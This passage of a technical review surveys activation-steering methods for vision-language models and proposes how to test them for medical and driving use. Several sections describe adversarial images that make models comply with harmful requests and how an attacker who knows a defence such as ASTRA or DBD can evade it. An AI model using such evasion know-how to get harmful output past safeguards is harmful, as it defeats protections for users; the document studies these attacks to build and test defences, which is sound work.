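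A curve of the model's accuracy would not fill this gap, and neither would a count of changed answers. In an invented example, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1 on a clean image, which is a difference of 2.2 in log-probability. Blur reduces the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, a difference of 0.4. A vector that shifts the difference by 1 towards "no" leaves the first answer alone and reverses the second. Anyone who counted answers would conclude that blur had made the vector more powerful, though its effect on the log-probabilities was the same. The useful curve would plot

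effect(s) = log-odds with steering at severity s − log-odds without steering at severity s

next to the error rates with and without steering. If the effect stayed constant while the benefit to accuracy vanished, the vector would still be pushing the model but there would be too little information left in the image to make the push useful. If the effect itself shrank, the strength or direction would be at fault, and an engineer might be able to correct that.

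### ASTRA: removing a harmful direction

Adversarial perturbations, small changes chosen to mislead a model, can also make it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024) built a defence against this, called ASTRA, in *Steering Away from Harm*, which was later published at the computer vision conference CVPR.

The vector comes from 16 adversarially altered ImageNet photographs. The researchers mask random sets of image tokens in each photograph to estimate which 15 contribute most to a harmful reply. They then run the model on the image with and without those 15 tokens, subtract the activations at the last token, and average the differences across photographs. The average, v, should represent what the harmful tokens add and exclude most of the photographs' ordinary content.

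ASTRA steers only the tokens that the model generates, and only if their activations point towards v:

h′ = h − α · max(‖h‖ · cos(h − h₀, v), 0) · v/‖v‖

Here h₀ is the average activation over 21 ordinary ImageNet photographs. Activations tend to cluster far from zero, so their angles to v all look alike unless h₀ is subtracted. In Qwen2-VL, with the smallest of four perturbation sizes, ASTRA lowered the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 67.3% to 6.1%. The share was 50.0% without h₀ and 64.5% with a random vector.

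The correction h₀ could work poorly in a new image domain. For an X-ray, h − h₀ includes the whole offset between X-rays and ImageNet photographs. If that offset points towards v, ASTRA will steer on harmless X-rays, and if it points away, ASTRA may not steer when it should. Computing h₀ as an average over some X-rays instead would fix this without labels, but Wang and colleagues did not test ASTRA on a specialist domain.

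The steering vector also reduced the success of attacks it had not been built for. The test kept the vector and strength from the smallest perturbation and used 12 images unlike the originals, including stripes, sketches and paintings, with perturbations from three algorithms. Attack success rates fell from 75–80% to 15–22% in Qwen2-VL, and from 69–90% to below 2% in LLaVA-1.5. The vector therefore transferred well to different-looking images, although the attacks were similar to those used to build it.

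Results were weaker in Qwen2-VL when the harmful request was written in the image as text. The rate fell from 38.75% to 33.75%, a difference of four requests out of 80, which could easily be chance. In MiniGPT-4, the rate fell much further on the same test, from 43.75% to 11.25%.

Steering appears to do little harm to performance on clean images. On MM-Vet, scores fell from 49.1 to 48.7 for Qwen2-VL and from 32.6 to 30.6 for LLaVA-1.5, while MiniGPT-4 gained slightly. Accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMBench moved by less than a point in all three models. These tests used only 100 and 200 questions, so they could miss a loss of a few points.

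### T-VSS: a new correction for every image

Jang, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *T-VSS*, defend CLIP used as a classifier, which picks the best-matching label for an image and generates no text. Their correction is not a fixed vector. For each image, T-VSS makes 63 altered copies by cropping, flipping and similar changes, and subtracts the original's features from those of each copy. It keeps the few directions that account for 90% of the variation, then looks for a shift Δ along them that makes the predictions more confident. It adds the same shift to the features of every copy,

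f̃ᵢ = (fᵢ + Δ) / ‖fᵢ + Δ‖

and averages the predictions, giving more weight to copies that agree with one another. This happens for every image, whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

On eight datasets, adversarial perturbations reduced the average accuracy of a medium-sized CLIP encoder from 61.4% to zero, and T-VSS restored it to 45.8%. Most of this recovery came from the weighted average of the copies, which reached 38.4% without the steering shift Δ. Adding Δ raised accuracy by another 7.4 points, and by 3.9 points in a smaller encoder.

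The correction is not built using any particular attack, so every attack is in a sense unseen. On photographs of flowers, T-VSS reached 50.6% accuracy in the main test and between 45.1% and 60.5% under six other attacks.

Average accuracy on clean images fell by only one percentage point, but the loss was much larger on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. Clean accuracy there fell from 42.2% to 34.8%, and in the largest encoder from 55.1% to 45.1%. The copies are probably to blame, since simply averaging over them lowered the medium-sized encoder's accuracy further, to 28.2%. On attacked satellite images, that encoder reached 7.5% with T-VSS, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. T-VSS refits its correction to each image, so these results do not test whether a vector carries over from photographs. They do suggest that a procedure that barely reduces accuracy on photographs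 can reduce it substantially on satellite images.

### An adversary who knows the defence

In the results so far, the attacker prepared the perturbation against the undefended model. Both teams also tested an attacker who knows the defence and can take it into account. For ASTRA, these are the percentages of harmful requests that succeeded, over the four sizes of perturbation:

| Model | No defence | ASTRA, attacker ignores it | ASTRA, attacker knows it |
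|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 44.5 to 53.6 | 9.1 to 15.5 | 13.6 to 24.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.8 to 56.4 | 4.5 to 13.6 | 30.0 to 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | 67.3 to 76.4 | 5.0 to 18.2 | 58.2 to 69.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ASTRA still protects the models in most cases. That is fair for MiniGPT-4, but Qwen2-VL lost nearly all of its protection against harmful requests. It kept more of its protection against producing toxic text, scoring 9 to 25 out of 100 for toxicity, compared with 51 to 56 without a defence.

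T-VSS had a similar collapse in the medium-sized encoder, where accuracy fell from 50.6% to 4.0% on flowers and from 37.4% to 7.2% on textures. The smaller encoder still scored 40.1% on flowers and 26.7% on textures. It may have done better because its main tests used perturbations only a quarter as large.

A defence like ASTRA removes the part of an activation that lies along the steering vector v. An attacker who ignores the defence leaves that part in place, but one who knows v can favour perturbations whose harmful effect does not depend on v. Such perturbations may well exist if, as Venkatesh and Kurapath argue for text models, many different vectors can have the same effect. So a test with fixed perturbations measures whether the defence stops attacks designed for the undefended model.

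DBD, a defence that Jang and colleagues compare with their own, is an extreme example. It rebuilds an image's features along a single direction. On Caltech101, a set of photographs of everyday objects, it classified 98.8% of attacked images correctly but only 90.4% of clean ones. An attack is unlikely to make an object easier to recognise, so DBD probably exploits a trace that the perturbation leaves. An attacker who knew this might be able to avoid leaving the trace. DBD's accuracy on attacked images was 60.9% with another version of the encoder and the same threshold.

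Wang and colleagues say it is often unrealistic to assume that an attacker has complete knowledge. A company could keep its vector secret, for example, though this gives limited protection if the model's weights and the method are public. An attacker can also influence the activations without access to them, by changing the image. Balakrishnan and Phute (2025) report in *VISOR++* that images can be optimised to reproduce the effect of steering vectors.

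### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Tests with blur or noise measure average-case robustness, meaning how often the model fails when the corruption comes from some natural or random process. Adversarial tests try to measure worst-case robustness, which is how often at least one permitted change makes the model fail. For images x and permitted changes τ,

average-case error = average over x and τ of error(τ(x))

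worst-case error = average over x of [maximum over τ of error(τ(x))]

For the same set of changes, worst-case error is never lower than average-case error and can be far higher. Jung and colleagues tried 15 exposure shifts on each question, and at least one shift flipped Qwen3-VL's answer on 47.6% of questions. If all the questions were equally fragile, a single random shift would flip the answer only about 4% of the time, since 1 − 0.96¹⁵ is about 0.46. An adversary is not limited to random shifts, so it could flip more answers than 15 random attempts do.

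The gap is much wider for changes to individual pixels. A colour image of 448 by 448 pixels consists of about 600,000 numbers, so it can change in about 600,000 independent directions. Suppose that the model's answer depends mainly on how far the image moves in one of them. Random noise spreads over all the directions, so typically only about 1/775 of its length (1/√600,000) lies along the one that matters. An adversarial perturbation can lie entirely along that direction. A steered model could therefore pass a test with strong random noise and fail on an adversarial change hundreds of times smaller.

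Random corruption tests can't rule out adversarial failures, however many images they include. If a steered model makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly corrupted images, its failure rate on such images is probably below 0.3%, but an adversary needs to find only one that fails. An adversarial test measures robustness only to the attack it uses, and a better attack can lower the result. Adversarial tests also can't replace corruption tests, because fog or a dirty lens changes an image far more than most adversarial tests allow. A vector that withstands tiny adversarial changes may therefore still fail in bad weather.

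## Does fitting the vector to each image help under distribution shift?

Methods that fit the steering to each input often beat a single fixed vector on benchmarks of everyday photographs. Their advantage on unfamiliar kinds of image is much less clear, because their papers include few tests on images unlike those used to build the methods. They may do no better there, because the component that does the fitting usually comes from source-domain data too and can fail on new images, as a fixed vector can.

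### What an average leaves out

The right change in behaviour can depend on the input. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, illustrate this with requests typed onto generated pictures. To be safe, a model should refuse to help with hacking but suggest seeing a professional when asked for financial or medical advice. For each request, the researchers had LLaVA-1.5 process a suitable and an unsuitable reply, and took the difference in activations as that request's vector. These vectors were very similar only when the requests called for the same kind of reply.

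An average over all of them is therefore a compromise. The average vector lowered a harmfulness score from 0.276 to 0.161, while a vector built only from refusals lowered it to 0.089. But the average vector raised the share of advice requests that the model referred to a professional from 25.0% to 32.9%, while the refusal vector raised it only to 27.6%.

On POPE, the yes/no questions about objects in photographs, the fixed average did worse than no steering at all. Parekh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of objects in the questions, but the way they built the vectors suggests a simpler explanation. Each vector is the activation for the correct answer minus the activation for the incorrect one. If a is the change in activation from "no" to "yes", the vector contains +a when the object is present and −a when it is absent. POPE has equally many questions of each kind, so in the average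 this part cancels:

½(+a) + ½(−a) = 0

Whatever else correct answers have in common remains. VTI's vectors are also fixed, and they raised the same model's accuracy on POPE by almost seven points. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against this particular average than against fixed vectors in general.

### A network that predicts the vector

In use, nobody can supply the correct answer, so the method in *Learning to Steer*, called L2S, predicts the vector instead. Its input x is the activation at the last token of the question. A small network with 100 hidden units turns this into a vector,

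v(x) = W tanh(Ux + b) + c

and the method adds αv(x) to every token the model generates. Training adjusts W, U, b and c until v(x) is close to the vectors computed from known answers, which takes about a minute on one graphics card. These are LLaVA-1.5's accuracies on POPE, in per cent. The three sets differ in how the benchmark picks the absent objects: at random, from common objects, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture.

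| POPE questions | No steering | Fixed average | L2S | Vector from the known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.1 | 83.5 | 87.7 | 89.9 |
| Popular | 80.2 | 78.4 | 83.8 | 88.3 |
| Adversarial | 77.0 | 76.2 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

The sign of a depends on the answer, so the network has to estimate whether the object is present. This makes L2S partly a probe that recovers information the model has but doesn't fully use. For chest X-rays, the question would be whether a network trained on everyday objects can detect fluid around a lung.

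The published tests do not show whether fitting the vector to each image helps under distribution shift. Training and test questions both came from POPE, where each set has 3,000 questions about only 500 photographs. Unless the researchers put all the questions about each photograph in the same split, the network had already seen most of the test photographs during training. The benefit was much smaller for captions of MSCOCO photographs, where two measures of object hallucination each fell by about one percentage point.

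For harmful requests, L2S scored 0.082, statistically indistinguishable from the fixed refusal vector's 0.089. L2S did better at referring people to professionals, with 39.5% against 32.9% for the fixed average, but these percentages are consistent with a test set of 76 requests, in which case the difference would be only five replies. A fixed vector may be enough where the desired behaviour is always the same.

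### A database of vectors

DMAS, the method in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, picks from a small set of steering vectors. The researchers sorted questions from two benchmarks, AMBER and SEED, into four clusters by meaning. Within each cluster, they ran the model on each image and question twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. They then averaged the differences between the two runs in the last-token activations of the attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention.

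The database stores each cluster's vector Dᵢ under a key kᵢ, which is the average text embedding of the cluster's questions. For a new question q with embedding E(q), the method chooses

i* = the i with the largest cos(E(q), kᵢ)

and adds αDᵢ* to the heads where the differences were largest. It also adds a visual vector, built from pairs of clean and noisy images, with its own strength β.

DMAS lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 51.0% to 30.8%, compared with 35.8% for VTI. The share fell less in newer models, from 47.4% to 43.2% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.4% to 26.4% in InternVL3. When the researchers merged the four clusters' vectors into one, the gains shrank, and Qwen-VL did worse on questions about position than without steering.

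There is also some evidence that DMAS helps on less familiar material. It raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 52.8% to 62.3% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and from 43.4% to 56.0% on ViQuAE, which asks about named people, places and things. VTI lowered accuracy on both by about a point. Qwen-VL's gains from DMAS were smaller, at 1.6 and 4.0 points. This is the most encouraging comparison between an adaptive method and a fixed one, but DMAS and VTI differ in much more than the database, and the test doesn't include the merged vector. The results also don't separate photographs from diagrams.

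More importantly for distribution shift, DMAS chooses the vector without using the image, so a scan and a holiday photograph with the same question get the same Dᵢ. Because DMAS adapts to the question, its results depend on what its database contains. With a database built only from POPE's questions about whether an object is present, LLaVA-1.5's score on colour questions fell from 173 to 153, barely above the 151 it scored without steering.

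### A learned steering module

SteerVLM goes further and computes a new adjustment for every token. Sivakumar and colleagues give the module two prompts, one describing the wanted behaviour and one describing its converse, such as "Bright colors are energizing" and "Bright colors are overwhelming". At each layer, a small attention network compares the token's current activation with its unsteered value and with the activations of the two prompts, and outputs an adjustment s. A gate then outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each dimension, so that

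h′ = h + λ(g ⊙ s)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and λ is the overall strength. The same module serves all layers and adds only 0.14% to the model's parameters.

The module was trained on 61,391 web images from CC3M, with replies written by a larger model. None of the data was about hallucination, yet with suitable prompts the module raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE-style questions from 84.5% to 86.4%. Simply subtracting the activations of the two prompts at each layer achieved 84.9%. The gate seems to matter, because using one value for all dimensions lowered a score for following the target prompt from 0.78 to 0.59.

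The module therefore carried over to a new behaviour, but the test images were MSCOCO photographs, similar to many in CC3M. Sivakumar and colleagues call SteerVLM "robust to semantic shifts", by which they mean changes in prompt wording.

### How strongly to steer each word

Other methods keep the direction fixed and adapt only the strength. The method in *Steer Where It Matters* runs the model twice for each new word, once with the image and once without, and measures how much the two sets of word probabilities differ (their KL divergence). The larger this visual sensitivity, VS, the stronger the steering. Leaving out two tuning constants, some smoothing and a cap, the strength is

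λ = λ_min + (λ_max − λ_min) · σ((VS − μ)/s)

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of VS on a calibration set.

An ablation on AMBER compared a fixed steering strength with one set for each word, using the same vector. The fixed strength reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses with a hallucination from 36.4% to 28.1%, but it also reduced the share of real objects that the model mentioned from 50.3% to 44.5%. Setting the strength for each word reduced the share of responses with a hallucination to 19.7% and raised the share of real objects mentioned to 51.8%, but it doubled the running time.

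The researchers built and refined the vector with human-corrected answers about images, and most of their benchmarks use everyday photographs. HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions, is a partial exception. Accuracy on it rose from 55.5% to 63.2% for Qwen2.5-VL, but only from 45.7% to 46.5% for LLaVA-1.5.

### When to steer, and what a wrong decision costs

In *AMBISTEER*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) steer models to handle ambiguous questions, such as "What is the man holding?" about a picture of several men. The model should ask which man the user means or answer for each of them. If there is only one man, it should just answer. With a prompt and a steering vector combined, the model responded in one of the two ways meant for ambiguous questions to 86.4% of ambiguous questions, but also to 66.3% of clear ones.

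AmbiSteer adds a gate, a linear classifier that uses the activation at the last prompt token to predict whether the question is ambiguous. The method adds the vector if the prediction is yes and subtracts it otherwise. With the gate, the special replies appeared for 73.6% of ambiguous questions and 17.0% of clear ones, and the models handled 77.0% of questions appropriately, up from 59.0%.

The same study measured what happens with worse and better gates. These are the percentages of appropriate replies on ClearVQA, the harder of its two datasets, where the gate was right 77.2% of the time:

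| Model | Prompt only | Random gate | AmbiSteer's gate | Perfect gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 55.2 | 55.3 | 73.2 | 87.0 |
| Molmo2 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 75.2 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.0 | 49.0 | 73.8 | 92.7 |

For Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL, steering with a random gate is worse than not steering. The table also allows an estimate of how good a gate has to be. If the gate is right with probability q, and equally often for clear and ambiguous questions, the result should be about

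random + (2q − 1) × (perfect − random)

With q = 0.772, this predicts 72.5%, 76.2% and 72.8%, all within about one percentage point of the measured results. Setting the prediction equal to the prompt-only result gives a break-even gate accuracy of about 59% for Molmo2 and 66% for Qwen3-VL. If unfamiliar images lowered the gate's accuracy from 77% to 60%, Qwen3-VL would do better without steering.

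A fall of that size is plausible. On the same questions, classifiers built on CLIP and three similar models were right only 59.7% to 66.3% of the time. On AQuA, the other dataset, a classifier that used only the words of the question was right 83.7% of the time, so gates can also learn patterns of wording that may not hold elsewhere. Riedler and colleagues trained a separate gate for each dataset, and report no test of a gate on the dataset it wasn't trained on or on specialist images.

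### Adapting to a single unlabelled image

Spectrum-Aware Test-Time Steering (STS) doesn't use a trained predictor. *Test-Time Spectrum-Aware Latent Steering for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Dafnis and Metaxas, 2025) introduces it for classifiers like CLIP, which don't generate text. CLIP embeds an image as z and a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", as t_c, then picks the class whose t_c has the highest cosine similarity with z. STS steers the class embeddings without changing the image embedding or the encoders.

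Before seeing any image, the method finds the main directions B in which the class embeddings vary. For each new image, it makes many cropped and otherwise altered copies, keeps those on which CLIP is most confident, and searches for a few coefficients γ that make the average prediction over these copies more confident. Confidence here means low entropy, H = −Σ p log p, and a penalty keeps the shift small. The new class embeddings are

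t′_c = (t_c + Bγ) / ‖t_c + Bγ‖

After classifying the image, STS discards γ and starts afresh.

Every class receives the same shift, so without the rescaling in this formula, each score would change by the same amount, z·Bγ, and the probabilities would stay the same. Dividing by ‖t_c + Bγ‖ makes some classes slightly easier to choose and others harder, so a method like this can correct a poor balance between classes.

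Dafnis and Metaxas tested STS on four variants of ImageNet, including sketches and artistic renderings, and on specialised sets such as flowers and textures. They report that it mostly beats or matches other methods that adapt to single images. It is up to eight times faster than adapting the text prompt and uses a twelfth of the memory.

It is less certain that the steering itself produces the gains. In *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) separately measured the effect of each step in several related methods that also keep the most confident copies. On a set of difficult photographs, selecting the copies raised accuracy by 18.94 points, while the optimisation step that followed lowered it by 0.03. They did not test STS, and its shift differs from the updates they studied, but it selects copies in the same way and minimises the same quantity. In T-VSS,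 the per-image defence that Jang and colleagues built for CLIP, averaging over copies likewise accounted for most of the accuracy recovered.

In the same audit, Sukumar and Thayasiyam looked at errors that a better choice of copies could have fixed, because CLIP classified at least one copy correctly. On these images, CLIP's confidence was higher for a correctly classified copy than for a misclassified one only 50.3% of the time, so choosing by confidence was no better than chance. Ranking the copies partly by how much of the image each one contains improved accuracy on 14 of 15 datasets.

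### How adaptation itself can fail

All these methods replace αv with α(x)v(x), a vector whose strength or direction depends on the input. If the rule for computing it comes from photographs, that rule is another component that has to work on scans. For example, L2S outputs c plus a mixture of the 100 directions in W for every image. If the change that would help on a scan doesn't have this form, the network can't produce it.

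Calibrating on photographs can also make the method steer too weakly on scans. Suppose visual sensitivity on photographs has a mean μ of 1.0 and a standard deviation s of 0.5. An important word with a sensitivity of 2.0 then receives σ(2), or 88% of the available range of strengths. If the model makes less use of scans, a word naming a real finding might have a sensitivity of only 0.4. It would receive σ(−1.2), or 23%, so the method would steer weakly where the image matters most. Recomputing μ and s on scans would correct this without labels. The colour-swap formula has no such calibration because it sets the size of each change from the activation itself, but its directions are still fixed.

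A database can fail by returning the wrong vector. Suppose an engineer modifies DMAS to choose by image instead of by question, with embeddings of three numbers: lack of colour, everyday scenery and human anatomy. A chest X-ray has the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6). One database entry comes from greyscale street photographs, with the key (0.8, 0.6, 0), and another from colour photographs of people, with the key (0, 0.8, 0.6). The cosines with the X-ray are

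greyscale street photographs: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.64

colour photographs of people: 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

so the method picks the street photographs. In those, the model tended to invent pedestrians and cars, and the stored vector makes it less ready to report things. If the X-ray shows a fractured rib and the unsteered model gives "yes, there is a fracture" a probability of 0.60, a vector that lowers the log-odds by 1 reduces this to 0.36. The model now misses the fracture. The X-ray and the street photographs are both grey, but that has nothing to do with the mistakes the model makes on them.

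### Can a gate abstain?

The method could avoid the harm by not steering when no database entry is close to the image. If a photograph usually has a cosine above 0.9 with its own entry, a threshold of 0.8 would leave the X-ray unsteered, and the probability would stay at 0.60. DMAS has no such threshold and always uses the nearest entry, while AmbiSteer's gate only determines whether the vector is added or subtracted. Not steering prevents the harm but brings no benefit, so a gate that turned steering off for every scan would have a transfer ratio of zero.

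A method that fits the vector to each image also has to recognise unfamiliar images, and a classifier's confidence is a poor way to detect them. A linear gate computes σ(w·h + b), and a new domain adds an offset δ to the activation h. If w·δ is 3, an input that should get a probability of 0.5 gets 0.95 instead. This high confidence comes from the domain shift itself, so a rule to abstain below 0.9 would not catch it.

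Some existing gates can leave inputs unsteered. Riedler and colleagues describe a text-only method, CAST, that steers only when the input meets a learned condition. ASTRA, the defence against harmful requests, and FlipDir, the method for reversing answer flips, also leave some activations unsteered. FlipDir's gate was used on medical images, where steering changed more of Qwen3-VL's answers to clean pictures than it did in robot scenes. However, the gate responds to uncertainty and is not designed to detect an unfamiliar domain.

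None of the papers on L2S, DMAS, SteerVLM, token-level steering or AmbiSteer reports a gate that abstains on unfamiliar kinds of image, but work on image classifiers comes closer. *SPeaR* (2026) compares the average entropy of a batch of images with a threshold before adapting to it, partly because minimising entropy can reinforce confident mistakes. *IMSE* (Baek, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the distribution of the incoming images, detects when the domain changes and retrieves settings from earlier adaptation. This improved accuracy by 3.4 percentage points in tests where the domain kept changing. The settings are adjustments to the model's weights, but a steering method could choose its vectors in the same way.

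## What testing would justify relying on steering in a safety-critical system?

To justify relying on steering, a team would have to test the complete system, with the vector in place, on the kinds of image it will be used on. The size of that test weakens one argument for transferred vectors, that they save data. VTI needed only 50 captioned images to build its vectors, whereas showing that a system fails on fewer than 1% of scans takes at least 300 labelled scans. A hospital that can label 300 scans can label 50 more and build an in-domain vector. In safety-critical work, transfer matters more for predicting what will happen on images the test didn't cover, such as those from a new scanner.

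If the whole system passes, tests with random vectors and transfer ratios are mostly unnecessary for a decision about exactly the tested conditions. They matter when conditions change. A system that passed because the vector corrected a bias towards answering "no" may respond to new patients quite differently from one that passed because the vector improved its use of the image. The extra comparisons also show when a sentence in the prompt would have worked as well.

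There seems to be no agreed protocol for testing steering vectors. A reasonable one would combine the usual testing practices for medical and vehicle software with comparisons that many steering experiments left out.

### State the images, the users and the errors that matter

Suppose a group of hospitals wants a steering vector that reduces false findings in draft reports on chest X-rays. Before testing it, they should write down which scanners, views and patients the system is for, what the prompt asks, who reads the drafts and what those readers do with them. They should also list what is out of scope, such as children's X-rays, because the system will need a way to handle those images when they turn up.

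*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends that medical device manufacturers describe compatible input devices, intended users and their training, and how clinicians will use the output. It also recommends setting the criteria for success and failure in advance.

For a steering vector, those criteria need a separate limit for each type of error, since reducing false findings can increase missed ones. The team might require false findings to fall by at least 10% and allow missed findings to rise by no more than 1%. The right limits depend on how the hospital uses the drafts.

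Testing should also include the people who use the system. For tools that help clinicians interpret images, the FDA notes that the main evidence usually comes from reader studies, which compare clinicians working with and without the tool. Steering makes such a study more important because a radiologist may check a draft less carefully when it has fewer obvious mistakes, so the final reports could get worse even if the drafts improve.

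### Freeze the whole recipe

Before anyone opens the test set, the team should freeze the vector, the model's weights, the method for resizing or tiling images, the prompt, the layer, the steered tokens, the steering strength, any gate and its thresholds, and the text-generation settings. A dated checksum (a short code that changes if anything in the files does) lets an outsider confirm that the team tested what it later released.

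The team also needs separate data for building the vector, choosing the settings and testing. Tan and colleagues split each of their datasets 40%, 10% and 50% for these purposes, which is sensible when data are plentiful.

Many transfer experiments used target data to choose the steering strength or which tokens to steer. This is good engineering, but the results then don't show that steering transfers without target data. A team should therefore report one result with every setting taken from the source domain and another after tuning on a stated number of labelled target images. A hospital can use the difference to judge how much tuning on its own labelled images would help.

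Once testing begins, developers may be tempted to adjust the steering strength slightly and run the test again. The FDA recommends hiding the test data from developers to prevent "opportunistic tweaking". The risk is considerable with steering because trying another strength takes minutes. If a team tests 20 useless versions, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

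### Test on a grid of sources and targets

A grid keeps apart the different claims about generalisation. Each row is a vector, each column is a set of test images, and the team runs every combination:

| Vector built on | Photographs | X-rays, hospitals A to C | X-rays, hospitals D to F | CT scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | In-domain | New image domain | New image domain | New image domain |
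| X-rays, hospitals A to C | New image domain | In-domain | New hospitals | New kind of scan |
| CT scans | New image domain | New kind of scan | New kind of scan | In-domain |

If the vector built on data from hospitals A to C works at D to F but the photograph vector does not, steering transfers between hospitals but not from photographs to scans. Calculating a transfer ratio for hospitals D to F also requires a vector built on separate patients from those hospitals.

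The groups should follow whatever is likely to vary in use, which means hospitals and scanners for X-rays, regions and sensors for satellite images, and vehicles, cameras and towns for driving. Splitting image by image at random would put neighbouring frames from one drive into both the building set and the test set, making the vector look more general than it is. According to Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, a legal commentary, the FDA's draft asks for validation data from different sites than the training data. The draft itself suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, and recommends separate results by site and by equipment.

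An experiment that replaces photographs with X-rays usually changes the questions too. To separate the two effects, the team can ask the same plain question, such as "Is there a metal object in this image?", about both photographs and X-rays, then reword it in clinical language for the same X-rays. If the specialist system uses a fine-tuned model, the tests should include photographs even if no user will submit one, because a steering failure on photographs suggests that fine-tuning is the cause.

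Each column also needs copies of its images degraded to several levels, from slightly blurred to unreadable by a person. If anyone has a motive to deceive the system, the columns need adversarial images made by someone who knows the vector and the gate. ASTRA, for example, did much better against attackers who ignored the defence than against those who accounted for it.

### Compare the vector with simpler explanations

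An improvement over the unsteered model can have many causes, so the test needs several comparisons:

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| No steering | Whether the vector helps at all |
| In-domain vector | How much steering can achieve on these images |
| Random vectors of equal length | Whether any disturbance would help as much |
| Vectors from shuffled labels, of equal length | Whether any direction in which these activations vary would help as much |
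| A push towards "yes" or "no", or a new cut-off | Whether the vector only shifts the balance of answers |
| A prompt | Whether an instruction would help as much |
| An unsteered retry | Whether a second attempt would help as much |

To make a shuffled vector, a researcher randomly reassigns the labels "hallucination" and "no hallucination" among the same examples, recalculates the difference of means, and scales the result to the length of the real vector. Any link to hallucination is now accidental, but the vector still points along directions in which activations from these images vary. A random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions lies mostly outside the few directions that account for most of the variation. It may therefore have little effect, which makes it an easier baseline to outperform than the shuffled vector.

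The steering vector needs to be compared with more than one random control vector, because a single control may be unusually harmless or harmful. If the real vector were no different from K controls, it would outperform them all by chance with probability 1/(K + 1), which is 5% for 19 controls and 1% for 99. Every control needs the same layer, tokens, strength and gate as the real vector.

Tests that compare steering with prompting should put as much effort into tuning the prompt as into tuning the vector. If a team tries 16 layers at six strengths, it would be unfair to compare the best of those 96 settings with the first prompt somebody wrote. On satellite images, a one-sentence warning in the prompt reduced hallucination more than a change to the word scores did, so prompting could easily beat steering in a fair comparison.

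If a system can retry after failing, its test should compare steered retries with unsteered ones, which the robot-navigation trials did not do. The team should randomly assign each failed run to one or the other. In the robot trials, steering rescued 59% of failed runs, and the robot succeeded on 37% of first attempts. If those were the true success rates of steered and unsteered retries, the team would need about 80 failed runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Since about 63% of first attempts failed, that would take roughly 250 trials, six times as many as the published test had.

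Similarly, a fair test of a method that runs the model twice for every word compares it with an unsteered model given the same amount of computing. For example, the unsteered model could write two reports and keep only the findings on which they agree.

### Report more than the average

Testers should report the transfer ratio with a confidence interval and the three error rates behind it. To get the interval, they can resample whole hospitals or drives a few thousand times, recalculate the ratio each time and take the middle 95% of the results.

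Next comes the share of inputs that steering moved the wrong way. In an invented test on 1,000 X-rays, steering corrects 60 wrong answers and spoils 40 right ones. Accuracy rises by two percentage points, with a standard error of

√(60 + 40 − 20²/1,000) / 1,000 = 1.0 percentage point

The 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to 4 points, so the vector probably helps on average. But 4% of patients now get a wrong answer where they would have had a right one, and a report that gives only the two-point gain leaves this out. If the model's output is randomly sampled, some of these answers would have changed even without steering. Running the unsteered model twice on the same images shows how many.

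For yes/no questions, the team should also report how often steering lowered the log-odds of the correct answer. Tan and colleagues found that the spread of steering effects across inputs was similar, or perhaps slightly smaller, after they changed the prompt. But the average effect had mostly fallen too, so a smaller spread would not mean that steering had become more reliable.

Results for the worst hospital, scanner or weather condition matter more than the average, because good results elsewhere don't help the people affected. But when a team tests many groups, the lowest result is partly bad luck. Suppose true accuracy is 80% in each of 20 groups and the team tests 100 images from each. Each result has a standard error of four percentage points, so the lowest of the 20 will typically be about 72% or 73%. The team shouldn't explain away a low result. It should test new images from that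 group and publish both results.

The results table needs a separate row for each type of error. For X-ray reports, these include false findings, missed findings, wrong locations and wrong severity, with the most dangerous conditions listed separately. For driving, missing a pedestrian and detecting one who isn't there are both dangerous, since sudden braking can cause a crash, but the two errors need different limits.

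Lastly, the team should publish results over a range of strengths, including zero and values above the frozen strength, to show how much room for error there is. Suppose the system meets all its limits at strengths from 0.6 to 1.1, and the frozen strength is 1. If a new scanner produces activations that are 20% shorter, the same vector is 25% larger relative to them, roughly equivalent to a strength of 1.25 on the old scanner. The system is then outside its safe range, although nobody has changed a setting.

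If users can adjust the steering strength, the test results need to cover each setting they can choose. The FDA recommends this for devices with several operating points, including separate results for important subgroups at each one.

### Look for damage elsewhere

A steering vector can meet every target for reducing hallucination and still damage other abilities, as VTI did with general visual reasoning. A hospital should check the abilities its system depends on, such as telling left from right, reading image labels, measuring, and expressing uncertainty. It should run these tests on its own kind of images, because a vector may make answers about scans worse even if it doesn't harm answers about photographs.

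Safety behaviour needs separate tests, even if the vector seems unrelated to it. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six text models towards traits with no explicit link to refusing harmful requests. Steering changed how often harmful requests succeeded in all six. When the requests included simple jailbreak wording, the success rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points for some traits and fell by as much as 50 for others.

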